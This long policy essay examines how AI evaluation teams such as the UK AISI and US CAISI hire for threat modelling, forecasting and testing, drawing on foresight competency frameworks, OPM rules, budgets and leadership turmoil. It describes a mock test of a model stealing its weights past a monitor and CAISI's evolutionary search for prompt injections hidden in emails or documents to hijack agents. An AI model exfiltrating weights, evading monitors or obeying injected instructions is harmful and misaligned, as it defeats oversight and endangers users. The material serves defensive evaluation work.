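| The model has ordinary work to do | Which task it must finish, and to what standard |
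| It copies the weights out | A mock network, a harmless file in place of the weights, and a destination |
| A monitor is watching | What the monitor can see, and how often it raises false alarms |
| The theft succeeds | Whether all three conditions must hold in the same attempt, and how many attempts to run |

The false-alarm rate is easy to forget, but it matters because no company would keep using a monitor that caught every theft by flagging everything. The specification should also cover what each result would mean. If the model succeeds, the modellers can ask whether a better monitor would stop it. If it fails, that step looks difficult for now, assuming the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability. Neither result shows whether the model would attempt the theft without being asked.

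For this work AISI wanted people who had produced detailed threat models or similar analyses, could reason carefully about uncertain situations, and knew either cybersecurity or AI safety research well. Practical experience with language models was desirable but not required. Making it optional seems workable only if the threat modellers work closely with the people who build the tests, because someone who has never watched an agent fail may well write a scenario that requires measurements nobody can make.

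### Whether forecasts mislead officials

One objection to giving officials forecasts is that they will remember the number and forget the uncertainty. The eight-month doubling time, for example, was out of date within about two months of publication, so a department that had built a three-year plan around it might have been better off with no forecast.

AISI's recruitment makes this risk a little worse. It asked its research scientists to turn results into "compelling narratives". For another post, described in AISI's *Transformative AI Engagement Officer*, it wanted "sharp, persuasive material that drives action" for meetings with ministers. One vivid future is usually more persuasive than a range of five. The institute also has an interest in ministers taking AI seriously, since they fund it. This doesn't mean its forecasts are biased, but someone who isn't responsible for persuading anyone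 should check them before the institute shares them.

Even a team that refuses to forecast assumes some pace of progress when it decides how hard to make its next test. Officials without a forecast will probably assume that next year will look like this one.

Ranges help officials look for decisions that hold up under several rates. A test of about 18 hours would be long enough for all four doubling times in the table, while a five-hour test would be enough only for the slowest. The brief's writer should give the range first, say what would change it, and date it so that nobody quotes it a year later. Officials also need to know enough to use the range. Wallich and a colleague developed training on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants, and a session on reading forecasts would fit well there.

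Triggers also limit the damage, because they work even when the forecast is wrong, as long as somebody keeps measuring. But they can leave too little time to respond. If hospitals need two years to secure their networks and the trigger gives six months' warning, the minister has to act on the forecast anyway.

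## Two foresight competency frameworks applied to an evaluation team

AISI wrote its own descriptions of the people it wanted for scanning and forecasting. A government without such descriptions might prefer to use a list of skills that foresight specialists have already published. Two of these lists, one from the Canadian government and one from an association of futurists, are detailed enough to apply to an evaluation team.

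### The Canadian framework

Policy Horizons Canada (2024), the Canadian government's foresight centre, lists ten competencies for public servants in five areas:

- Research: information collection and analysis; synthesis and sensemaking
- Communication: storytelling; design
- Engagement: facilitation; collaboration
- Thinking: futures thinking; systems thinking; meta-cognitive awareness
- Government acumen: understanding how government works

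Sensemaking is working out what ambiguous information means. Systems thinking is studying how the parts of a system affect one another, and meta-cognitive awareness is noticing how one's own background and habits of thought shape what one sees.

There are four proficiency levels. A novice relies on step-by-step instructions and makes frequent mistakes. An apprentice can apply the theory but still needs some supervision. A practitioner adapts to new situations and asks for help only with harder problems. An expert solves complex problems, contributes new ideas and often teaches others. Nobody has to be an expert in all ten competencies.

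Policy Horizons also distinguishes producers of foresight, who do the research and run the process, from users, who apply the results to policies and services. Producers need more skill in research, communication and thinking, while users need to be better at getting things done inside government. In an evaluation team, the producers would be the people who scan and forecast, and the users would include the engineers who build the tests. Policy Horizons' profile of a user doesn't fit these engineers well. They can manage without knowing much about budget cycles, but they have to be able to tell the producers which ideas can be built in time.

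Policy Horizons credits Zan Chandler with the framework but does not describe the research behind it. It intends the framework mainly for learning. Public servants assess their own level in each competency, pick the ones they want to improve and set goals.

### The futurists' model

The Association of Professional Futurists published its Foresight Competency Model in 2016. As Hines and colleagues describe it, a professional futurist has six core competencies:

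- Framing: defining the question, its context and its history
- Scanning: looking for signs of change
- Futuring: describing a most likely future and some alternatives
- Visioning: choosing a preferred future and committing to it
- Designing: making prototypes that help to explore or achieve it
- Adapting: helping an organisation develop options for different futures

Scanning has three sub-competencies: exploring (finding signs of change), collecting (putting them in a structured inventory) and analysing (evaluating them against agreed criteria). Adapting has only one, "strategizing", which covers weighing possible paths, connecting goals to strategies, and communicating the options. It also includes monitoring indicators that show which scenario is becoming more likely, and refreshing the whole process "every few years or as needed".

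We know much more about how this model was developed. A task force of 23 futurists from four continents worked to professionalize foresight, and a team of four then drafted the model using the US Labor Department's six-step process. They started from an existing textbook framework and went through eight versions before they were confident of a consensus. They also analysed more than three dozen futurist job descriptions, but used them to sort jobs by sector and seniority, not to choose the six competencies.

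In the Labor Department's process, validation means circulating the draft widely in the industry. Agreement among futurists is decent evidence that the list of six competencies describes what futurists do, but it doesn't show that people who are good at them give better advice, as the department's definition of a competency would require. That would be hard to show. A study published by the UK Government found only limited evidence on the impact of foresight work, mostly case studies of particular projects or units.

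### Choosing the next test

Suppose a testing body can build one new evaluation in the next five months, and has three proposals:

- a cyber range with people defending it
- a test of whether an AI agent can run a fraud against thousands of people from start to finish
- a test of whether a model can work out from photographs and video why a laboratory experiment failed

Policy Horizons describes its proficiency levels only in general terms, so the behaviours below illustrate what the lowest and highest levels might look like for this decision.

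| Competency | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Information collection and analysis | Gathers news about AI fraud from a list of sources that a colleague supplied | Looks for what those sources miss, such as frauds that banks never report |
| Synthesis and sensemaking | Summarises each item separately | Sees that cheap voice cloning and longer-running agents may together make large frauds practical, and says what would disprove this |
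| Storytelling | Describes a frightening scam | Tells the story step by step, so that engineers can see where AI helps and what to test |
| Design | Makes slides about the three proposals | Has engineers try a rough version of each test before anyone commits five months |
| Facilitation | Lets the most senior person settle the ranking | Collects everyone's ranking in writing, then spends the meeting on the largest disagreements |
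| Collaboration | Asks the police to comment on a finished proposal | Involves the police early enough for their case files to change the proposal |
| Futures thinking | Assumes next year's models will be slightly better than this year's | Checks whether each test would still be useful if progress stalled or sped up |
| Systems thinking | Considers the model's ability alone | Asks how banks would respond, and where criminals would go next |
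| Meta-cognitive awareness | Prefers the test closest to their own field, without noticing | Notices that a team of security specialists keeps ranking the cyber range first, and asks an outsider to argue against it |
| Understanding how government works | Submits the proposal after the budget is fixed | Knows which official could act on the result, and by when |

The futurists' model has no comparable description of levels. Hines and colleagues suggest that people rate themselves from one to ten, or just answer yes or no. But the six competencies roughly follow the course of a project, so they are easy to apply to the decision in order.

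The first competency is framing the question. An expert would ask which dangerous ability a model might gain in the next 18 months that the current tests would miss. A novice would ask, "What is the most dangerous thing AI could do?", which no test could answer. Framing also includes "retrospecting", which means studying the history of the topic back to its last major break. A testing body could look at which of its earlier tests were beaten sooner than expected, and why.

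A novice's scanning records might consist of 200 saved links. An expert would agree on the criteria with colleagues before the search, then note beside each item which of the three proposals it supports and how strongly.

In futuring, people suspend their preconceptions, describe the most likely future and then generate alternatives. A novice might generate vivid alternatives that make no difference to the choice. An expert looks for futures that would change the ranking of the three tests, such as one in which banks learn to stop most automated fraud before it reaches anyone.

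Visioning fits less well because a testing body can't choose how AI develops, but it can choose what it wants to be able to tell ministers. A novice might propose becoming a world leader in fraud evaluation, which doesn't tell the engineers what to build. An expert might propose that by next December the team should be able to say, within two weeks of receiving a model, whether it can carry out a fraud without human help.

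The prototypes futurists make in designing are usually meant to get people thinking. A novice might mock up a newspaper front page from 2030. An expert might write a mock report for each of the three tests, with invented results, and ask the minister's officials what they would do if the results were real. If the officials would do the same thing whatever the result, the test probably isn't worth spending five months on.

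A novice at adapting recommends the fraud test and does nothing more. An expert suggests starting with the parts that several proposals share, such as the software that records an agent's actions, and lists the signs that should make the team switch to another proposal.

### What carries over

Several of these skills, including sensemaking, would be as useful to a testing body as to any other part of government. The evidence for the fraud proposal might consist of a benchmark score, a few police reports and a rumour about an unreleased model, and somebody has to decide whether these together support it.

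Both frameworks also include challenging one's own assumptions. AISI could have benefited from doing more of this when it chose its indicators of progress towards AGI, since most of the experts it interviewed shared a view of how AGI would arrive.

Facilitation matters because an evaluation team mixes people who can't easily check one another's claims. The virologists who overestimated how many novices would finish the laboratory trial knew more about laboratories than the other forecasters did, so in an open discussion the others might well have deferred to them. A facilitator can reduce this risk by insisting that everyone write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

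Knowledge of government is probably the scarcest of these skills among recruits from AI companies. The Policy Horizons framework includes knowing how information moves through government and whose support a project needs at each stage. Even an excellent test is mostly wasted effort if its first result arrives a month after the decision it was meant to inform.

A testing body does not need to hire specialists for all of this. UK departments can commission foresight work from 35 approved suppliers, according to the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025). The office also offers civil servants an online masterclass of about two hours a week for three weeks, which is enough to learn what the tools are. Policy Horizons Canada warns in its training *Module 1* that combining foresight methods usefully takes skill that only comes from experience, so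 an employer shouldn't treat course attendance as evidence of more than novice level.

### Forecasting under another name

Policy Horizons does not list quantitative forecasting among its ten competencies. It says the future "cannot be predicted" and contrasts systems thinking with trying to predict how a system will behave. Nobody can know what AI will be able to do in 2028, but a forecaster who gives something a 70% probability isn't claiming to know, and a record of such forecasts would show whether the forecaster's judgement is good.

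The futurists originally called one competency "forecasting". European members objected strongly because the word had gone out of favour with futurists there. Hines, one of the model's four authors, writes in a blog post that they worried it would be confused with more traditional forecasting. The team considered "prospecting", decided it sounded too much like looking for gold, and settled on "futuring".

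Despite the change of name, futuring still includes forecasting a most likely future, and its listed methods include prediction markets and statistical models of trends over time. However, the model doesn't include attaching a probability to an outcome or checking the forecast later. A person could therefore rate themselves ten out of ten for futuring without ever having had a forecast scored for accuracy.

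Foresight doesn't have to be like this. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* sets out a method that combines horizon scanning and scenarios with crowd forecasting, in which many people estimate the chance of an event. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.)

The team may not need probabilities to choose between the three tests. In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible but assign no probabilities, because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. If one proposal is the best choice in all four scenarios, the team can build it without forecasting which scenario will occur.

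Often no proposal will be. Suppose the team scores the defended cyber range at 10 points if AI progress is fast (continues or accelerates) and 2 if it is slow, because slower models would simply fail it. It scores the laboratory test at 6 either way. If p is the probability of fast progress, the range is the better choice when:

10p + 2(1 − p) > 6

This works out at p > 0.5, so the team only needs to judge whether fast progress is more likely than not. If the engineers can redesign the range to give useful partial results for weaker models, making it worth 5 points even when progress is slow, the threshold falls to 0.2. Even a forecaster who is fairly sceptical about AI progress should then choose the range.

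The points are invented, and a real team would argue about them. But a team that picks the original range without discussing probabilities has implicitly assumed that fast progress is more likely than slow. Foresight specialists are right that a single number can give false confidence. The threshold helps because it shows how wrong the forecast would have to be to change the decision.

### Reading a model's result

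The other omission is the technical knowledge needed to interpret a model's result. The futurists' scanning includes evaluating each sign of change against agreed criteria, but the criteria don't help someone who has misunderstood the sign.

For instance, suppose a scanner had recorded the highest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol as evidence that "agents can now work for weeks". The scanner would have moved the fraud test up the ranking because of a scoring rule. Excellent sensemaking afterwards would only have made the mistake more convincing.

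The team needs the same knowledge to judge whether a proposal is feasible. A fraud test needs simulated victims, and if these are language models, they may be much easier or harder to fool than people. Somebody has to raise this problem before the team spends five months on the test. Neither framework includes broad knowledge of how companies train and test models, but AISI asked for it in its notices for its Strategic Awareness team.

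### Giving options and rebuilding tests

In the futurists' model, "adapting" means something closer to strategic advice than to revising tests. According to Hines, the competency used to be called "acting" and now includes some of what used to fall under planning. A futurist who is good at adapting helps an organisation see its options, persuades people to consider them, and watches for signs of which future is arriving.

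Suppose the testing body builds the fraud test, and eight months later a new model passes nearly all of it. The futurist's job would be to anticipate this and prepare the options: make the test harder, switch to the laboratory proposal, or accept that the ability exists and study safeguards instead. That work is useful, but neither framework covers the engineer's work of building the harder version, finding out whether the passes were genuine, and running older models on the new version so that the results remain comparable.

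A candidate could truthfully claim years of experience in adapting without ever having changed a test, so an interviewer should ask what the candidate changed and who did the work.

### The usual pace of foresight

The futurists' advice to refresh the process every few years suits many subjects, but it may be too slow for a team that tests cyber abilities. In two years, the length of the tasks models can complete would grow to 8 times its starting value at AISI's eight-month doubling time, and to about 34 times at its later estimate of 4.7 months. "As needed" allows more frequent revision, but someone who understands the indicators has to decide when it is needed.

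In foresight work, governments mostly look further ahead than an evaluation team can. The Government Office for Science uses a 2013 review's definition of horizon scanning, which is looking for threats and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term". A UK parliament can last five years, and in that time a model's time horizon would grow about 180-fold or about 7,000-fold at the same two rates. Neither figure should be used for planning, and the range is too wide to be much use to a test builder. It is more useful to forecast what models will do in the next year or two, but that period falls within the parliamentary term and so outside the definition.

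The guide is more flexible than its definition. It advises civil servants to choose a method based on how far ahead they want to look, and one of its seven suggested "pathways" is for testing policies when time is short.

The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) gives a broader picture of what governments scan for. It draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, and Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans* contributed a collection of 64 published technology scans. The OECD identifies advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering as important technologies, and says that early signals are hard to interpret. GAO's *On the Horizon* (2026), the second in a periodic series from the US Congress's audit office, covers brain implants, general-purpose robots and the removal of space debris. Published scans suit technologies like these. A new material, for example, tends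 to take years to get from the laboratory to the market, so a scan that takes months to publish is still in time.

A report on AI can be partly out of date when it is published. Hobbs and colleagues published theirs in February 2026 using evidence up to October 2025, including METR's older seven-month doubling time for software tasks. Their four scenarios are less dated than that figure because one of them already described faster progress.

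This suggests using scenarios for choices that an institute has to live with for years, and forecasts for nearer ones. The UK guide's example of a scenario matrix crosses two uncertainties, whether the UK leads in innovation and whether nations are open, to produce four possible worlds. A testing body could instead cross whether developers keep giving it access with whether downloadable models stay close behind the best closed ones. In the world with no access and a small gap, tests that run on downloadable models would keep most of their value, which is a reason to build any of the three proposals that way. The matrix doesn't show which of the three to build first. To decide that, the team needs a forecast for the next year or so and somebody to update it every time a leading model comes out.

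### Whether a generic framework is enough

Defenders of the two frameworks could reply that both are meant to be generic, and that each employer should add its own subject knowledge. Hines and colleagues say that users should adapt the model to the case at hand. It would be odd for a framework covering the whole Canadian public service to mention cyber ranges.

This answer is reasonable for technical knowledge but weak for forecasting. Estimating probabilities and checking them afterwards is as general a skill as storytelling. A health department could forecast hospital admissions, and a housing department could forecast rents. Policy Horizons included storytelling, so its omission of forecasting reflects a view of what foresight is. An employer who adds only subject knowledge won't correct that omission.

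Adding "understands AI" as an eleventh competency isn't enough, even for technical knowledge. An expert at sensemaking in housing policy can be a novice at it in AI, where they don't yet know which differences between two test results matter. If an assessor rates sensemaking and AI knowledge separately, this person gets full marks for the first and a low mark for the second, and the team may expect a colleague's technical knowledge to compensate. That works only if the colleague is present when the housing expert decides that a result is unimportant. It would be safer to describe each level of each competency with examples from AI evaluation, as in the table above, and to assess people on those.

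The OECD reached a more drastic conclusion when it designed training for officials in Lithuania, Italy and Malta. *Building anticipatory capacity and knowledge in government* explains that the OECD decided against using or adapting existing foresight frameworks, including the futurists' model. It had found existing courses too abstract and preferred to start from problems the three governments had, such as reliance on traditional planning methods. This gives some support to starting from the work of an evaluation team. I wouldn't put too much weight on it, though, because the OECD was designing courses rather than hiring people, and its own programmes have rather general titles such as "Proactive Leadership".

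Alongside foresight producers and policymakers, the OECD describes senior leaders, who provide the authority and resources for acting on foresight. An evaluation team needs this role, which the Canadian framework leaves out. A good forecaster and a willing engineer may agree that the fraud test should come next, but they can't build it if the head of the institute won't release anyone from maintaining the old tests.

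## The US federal AI competency model and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for most federal agencies, issued a competency model for AI work in 2024. It has 43 general competencies, such as flexibility, and 14 technical ones, including Testing and Validation. Policy Horizons and the futurists left each employer to add its own technical knowledge, but an evaluation team should have less to add to the OPM model because it was written for AI work.

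The US testing centre, still called CAISI for most of 2026, hires under OPM's rules. Its 2026 job notice for its Frontier Assessment team describes work much like that of AISI's evaluators, so it is a good test of how much the federal competency model helps.

### How OPM built the model

OPM issued the model in support of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in response to the AI in Government Act of 2020. OPM wanted agencies to hire AI staff for their practical skills instead of their degrees or previous job titles.

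OPM relied on surveys and focus groups. Employees and supervisors rated the importance of competencies and tasks, and OPM turned the results into tables that show which competencies agencies can use for hiring at each grade. It also ranked the competencies by their current importance and their likely future importance. OPM could check the accuracy of that forecast by repeating the survey in a few years.

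Ratings of a skill's importance, like the futurists' consensus, don't show that people with more of that skill do the job better. To show that, OPM would have to measure people's skills and, separately, the quality of their work, then test whether the two are correlated.

CAISI has too few staff to do this alone. Suppose it scored 25 employees on elicitation and on the quality of their evaluations, and found a correlation of 0.3 between the two scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A skill that predicted performance that well would be useful in hiring. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.62, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 people, roughly three times the centre's staff.

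President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The 2020 act is still law, so the competency model keeps part of its legal basis, but it is unclear whether OPM has revised the model since. The original ratings describe jobs as they were before AI agents could do much of the work, and some of the rankings have probably changed.

### The new standard for IT jobs

OPM has rewritten its requirements for information technology jobs, the category in which CAISI hires its technical staff. OPM's *Competency-Based Qualification Standard for the Information Technology Management Series, 2210* replaces two older standards and removes education as a minimum requirement. It has five proficiency levels, from awareness to expert. Applicants at grade GS-12 and above need a minimum level in nine general competencies. (GS stands for General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, which ends at GS-15.)

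At GS-13, the minimum is level 4 for customer service and level 3 for decision making, which OPM defines as including a willingness to commit to action in uncertain situations. Evaluators seem to need a higher minimum for decision making than for customer service, because the person on duty when an agent misbehaves has to stop an expensive test on incomplete evidence.

The nine competencies are a minimum. Each agency must carry out and document a job analysis, which it can use to add technical competencies or adjust the levels. In OPM's worked example, for a GS-13 cybersecurity specialist, the analysis identifies 19 important tasks, such as investigating security incidents, and adds six technical competencies to the general nine, all at level 4.

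CAISI could follow the same steps for an evaluator. One task might be getting a new model to show its full ability within a fixed token budget. Elicitation would then be a required competency, and CAISI would have to describe level 4, perhaps as the ability to tell whether a failure came from the model or the scaffold.

OPM also lets an agency accept someone who is weak in one competency if strengths in others make up for it and the agency documents its reasons. CAISI might want to do this for an excellent vulnerability researcher who is poor at customer service.

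### The Frontier Assessment notice

In the notice, NIST advertises for a "Member of Technical Staff" with five main duties:

- developing, adapting or running evaluations of US and foreign AI systems
- researching the state of AI, which includes tracking indicators of progress and running machine-learning experiments
- working with other teams to assess cyber, biological and chemical risks
- building and maintaining the software for experiments
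- explaining findings to government officials

The basic requirements are much less specific. Applicants need IT-related experience that demonstrates attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving, all of which a capable help-desk worker could have. OPM counts anyone who uses a unit's work as a customer, including other agencies, so an evaluator who finds out what the Pentagon needs to know before designing a test is providing good customer service.

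Technical screening comes under "specialized experience". The lower of the two pay bands requires a year of experience that shows an understanding of machine learning or software engineering and includes teamwork on technical projects and either technical AI research or software development. The higher band requires advanced expertise and experience designing research methods or systems and leading technical teams.

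Because of the word "or", quite different people could qualify, such as a software engineer who has never tested an AI model or a machine-learning researcher who has never maintained a system that other people depend on. A doctorate in virology wouldn't help, because applicants can't use education to qualify. That is reasonable for a job that involves working with biologists on other teams, provided those teams have biologists.

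| Duty | Nearest federal competency | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Develop, adapt or run evaluations | Testing and Validation (AI model) | Elicitation, and testing without the designers' help |
| Research the state of AI | External Awareness (AI model); Information Management (IT standard) | Measuring a trend, and forecasting how long it will last |
| Assess cyber, biological and chemical risks with other teams | Teamwork (IT standard) | Threat modelling, and enough security or biology to interpret a result |
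| Build and maintain test software | Technical Competence (IT standard) | Containing an agent during a test |
| Explain findings to officials | Oral Communication (IT standard) | Writing, and explaining uncertainty |

The specialised experience partly fills the first two gaps and covers software well, but it does not address the third. Neither the four basic requirements nor the nine in OPM's new standard include writing, which is surprising because the team produces briefings.

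The hiring rules also don't require anyone on the Frontier Assessment team to have expertise in statistics, which was missing from the AISI notices too. CAISI knows that it needs statistics, though. In NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the centre seeks researchers with expertise in measurement, and its projects include a technical report on estimating uncertainty with statistical models.

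### What direct hiring changes

NIST issued the notice under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip much of the normal federal hiring process when it faces a severe shortage of candidates. NIST doesn't rate or rank the applicants or give veterans their usual preference. It sends everyone who meets the minimum requirements to the official who makes the choice.

This is faster, and it lets a manager who understands evaluation choose the best evaluator, even if another applicant has a neater employment record. But the choice then depends heavily on that manager, and the application materials won't help much. NIST reads only the first two pages of a résumé. Applicants must answer questions about their technical qualifications, but four further narrative questions are optional and unscored. Applicants must certify that they wrote those answers without help from AI, which is understandable,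 though the job requires people who use AI well.

CAISI may test candidates later in the process, for example at interview. OPM's list of suitable assessments includes work samples, and a good one for this job would give candidates an afternoon to find two or three faults in a benchmark.

### Testing alongside the designers

In its definition of Testing and Validation, OPM assumes that the tester works alongside the system's designers, so the competency fits an evaluator less well than it first appears to. At an agency building a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, for example, the tester finds a fault, the designers fix it, and both want the chatbot to work.

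CAISI tests systems that other organisations built, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it cannot expect help from DeepSeek's designers. It works more closely with US developers. In a presentation to its advisers, NIST (2026) describes voluntary agreements that give CAISI access to models before and after release, and waive the developers' terms of service so that CAISI can try to break the models' safeguards. CAISI shares its results confidentially to help developers improve those safeguards. OPM's definition fits this work with developers fairly well, but an evaluator must also be ready to conclude that the designers are wrong.

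The same presentation describes a system CAISI built to attack AI agents automatically. The system tries to hijack an agent through instructions hidden in an email or document that the agent will read. It uses an evolutionary search, trying many attacks, keeping the most effective ones, and varying them to try again. CAISI then measures how much of this effort it takes to exploit each model. It found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist an attacker who adapts. Testers who only checked that a model met its designers' requirements would probably have missed this.

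DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* describes a Defense Department work role that comes closer, which includes judging how rigorous a test needs to be and reporting concerns to leaders. But one of its core tasks is to develop test plans that address specifications and requirements. No specification exists for how much a frontier model may help someone make a nerve agent, so somebody has to write a threat model for the evaluator to start from instead.

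Another problem is that OPM's tables confirm Testing and Validation for government-wide hiring only at the top grade. A "not rated" entry at a lower grade means that OPM has no government-wide rating to rely on, not that employees rated testing as unimportant. Perhaps too few people at those grades tested AI systems when OPM ran its survey.

CAISI's lower pay band corresponds roughly to GS-13 and GS-14, and its higher band to GS-15. A personnel officer who read "not rated" as a low score would therefore leave testing out of the requirements for most testing jobs. CAISI can still require testing in the lower band, but has to justify the requirement with its own job analysis.

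### External Awareness and Flexibility

Two general competencies in the model come closest to scanning and adaptation. The caution about unrated grades applies to both, but their definitions matter more.

External Awareness, as OPM usually defines it, means identifying and understanding economic, political and social trends that affect the organisation. Someone with this competency would know that Chinese models are catching up with American ones, but the Frontier Assessment team needs someone who can estimate the gap in months, on specific tasks and with a stated uncertainty. CAISI's work also includes assessing how US and foreign capabilities "may evolve", which is forecasting, but candidates are not asked for a forecasting record in either the notice or the page for interested applicants.

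The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, wants the centre to do much more of this. Its paper *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes that the centre send senior national security officials a quarterly report on international AI competition, with a classified annex. The paper argues that a small office could have predicted AI's demand for electricity years in advance by extrapolating trends.

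That is partly hindsight. The trend in computing power did continue, but a forecaster in 2022 had to decide which of many trends would. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber abilities fell from eight months to 4.7 in a single winter. The proposed quarterly report is still sensible, because it would at least limit how out of date an official's figures could be.

Flexibility means being open to new information and changing one's behaviour or methods in response. Evaluators need it, but someone who is willing to replace a broken test may not know how.

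CAISI's own job descriptions cover adaptation better than the federal model does. For a research scientist on another team, Applied Systems, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* lists adapting evaluation techniques, developing new ones where needed, and studying the faults of benchmarks and automated scoring. An interviewer can ask about these tasks. If CAISI turned them into a competency with levels, it would have a better description of adaptation than OPM, Policy Horizons or the futurists provide.

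### Staff, money and pay

The America First Policy Institute puts the centre's staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees. Most are computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning specialists with experience at AI companies, universities or start-ups.

Published figures for the centre's budget mostly describe the same money, counted in different ways. The centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The America First Policy Institute's total of $30 million is the sum of those three years. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) gives about $15 million a year because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

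IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for about 29 people. That is close to the actual headcount and would leave almost nothing for computing power, so the loan must matter a good deal.

The Applied Systems job offered $120,579 to $195,200. The upper figure was the limit for ordinary federal salaries in 2025, and bonuses could raise total pay to at most $250,600. The America First Policy Institute says the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000. Its source is a website that collects pay reports from employees, and the figure probably includes shares, so the comparison is rough. But even if the true figure were a third lower, an evaluator on the maximum federal salary could earn far more in the AI industry.

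Paying 25 people the maximum of $250,600 instead of $195,200 would cost an extra $1.4 million a year. That is 14% of the $10 million budget, and they would still earn only about half the industry figure.

Federal ethics rules widen the gap for people already in the industry, who may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. The notice also requires a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of joining and every year afterwards. The restriction on shares is worth keeping because evaluators shouldn't own part of a company whose model they are testing, but it deters some of the people who know most about frontier models.

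Direct-hire authority doesn't help with any of this, because it speeds up hiring without making the job more attractive. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST asked its outside advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

### Insecure jobs and a missing director

On the first day of the second Trump administration, in January 2025, OPM sent a memo suggesting that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who are mostly recent recruits and easier to dismiss than other staff. The centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, was about a year old, so nearly all its staff were on probation. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, describes the memo as an existential threat to the institute. OPM later clarified that it was not directing agencies to fire anyone, and the institute kept its staff.

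The centre could still lose evaluators just as they become useful. Under the Frontier Assessment notice, a new employee may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless someone certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". An evaluator could therefore lose the job because a manager forgets the paperwork or a new administration declines to sign it. The appointment also appears to be temporary, since the notice allows an extension of up to four years.

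The centre's leadership has been less stable than its staff. In April 2026, its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days. An Associated Press story in La Nación says officials fired him, while MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

If the Post is right, this could make recruitment harder. Many of the centre's staff also come from AI companies, and others considering the move may conclude that their experience will count against them. Still, there are good reasons to worry about a director who used to work for a company the centre tests.

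Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, became CAISI director about a week after the Post's report and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. According to *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* (Morris), the Commerce Department gave no reason for the resignation and expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In early November, Raman still held both jobs.

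The Associated Press also reports that other staff have left, without giving a number. In a team of 25, two departures can remove everyone who knows how a particular test works. An acting head who also has to run all of NIST may well put off deciding which test to retire and whether to publish an embarrassing result.

In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Secrecy also makes recruitment harder, because researchers build their reputations on published work. If evaluators can't show anyone their results, taking a federal job leaves a gap in their record in addition to cutting their pay.

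### Proposals to strengthen the centre

The centre has no basis in statute, so a Commerce Secretary could rename or close it without asking Congress. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, thinks the centre will eventually need close to $100 million. He proposed an amendment to provide that amount, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the centre would need.

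| Funding level | Annual amount | Most people it could pay for at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 29 |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 57 |
| "Limited" centre, as estimated by IFP | $26 million | 74 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 77 |
| America First Policy Institute's proposal | $50–100 million | 143–286 |
| "Equipped" centre, as estimated by IFP | $84 million | 240 |
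| Obernolte's estimate | About $100 million | 286 |

The headcounts are upper limits, since they leave no money for computing power or outside contracts. Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, but in November the Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

IFP's $84 million would cover all the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre. The largest part, $24.6 million, is for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million is for running evaluations and monitoring AI. IFP notes that evaluators have to experiment with scaffolds and read hundreds of pages of model reasoning.

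IFP seems to overestimate how long tests will last, though. It expects finished tests to run "for many years before needing major updates", which would let the centre hire most of its engineers early and move them to other work later. But AISI already needs a harder version of the cyber range it spent five months building.

Suppose, for illustration, that the centre needs 20 tests and each takes two person-years to build. Keeping the set up to date would take eight builders if each test lasts five years, but 40 if each lasts one year. Some tests will last longer than others, but with a budget based on IFP's assumption, the centre would probably let the engineers go just when the first tests need replacing.

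IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it matched the UK's spending as a share of the government budget. This isn't a good reason to spend more, because a cyber range doesn't cost more to build for a larger country.

The America First Policy Institute wants OPM to let some AI jobs exceed the federal pay ceiling, and suggests that Congress let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal rules on hiring and pay. Twenty exceptions would cover most of the centre's technical staff. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House committee that the centre needs more resources and should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Short tours would make lower government pay easier to accept, but the centre would have to keep good records, because everyone who built a test might have left by the time it needs revising.

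A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't by itself fill the director's post or protect an individual evaluator's job at the end of a trial year. Some people hope for more from the White House, which recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The Associated Press found critics who fear that this arrangement will politicise the results and other people who think it could bring the centre prominence and money, and both could happen.

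### The case for a small centre

Nobody cited here argues that $10 million is enough, but IFP's report contains much of the case for keeping the centre fairly small. AI companies are already good at testing general abilities, so IFP assigns few government staff to that. It thinks researchers outside government can do much of the work on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack, and other agencies can help build the weapons-related tests. IFP's $26 million version of the centre would still run the core tests for national security risks on new American and foreign models.

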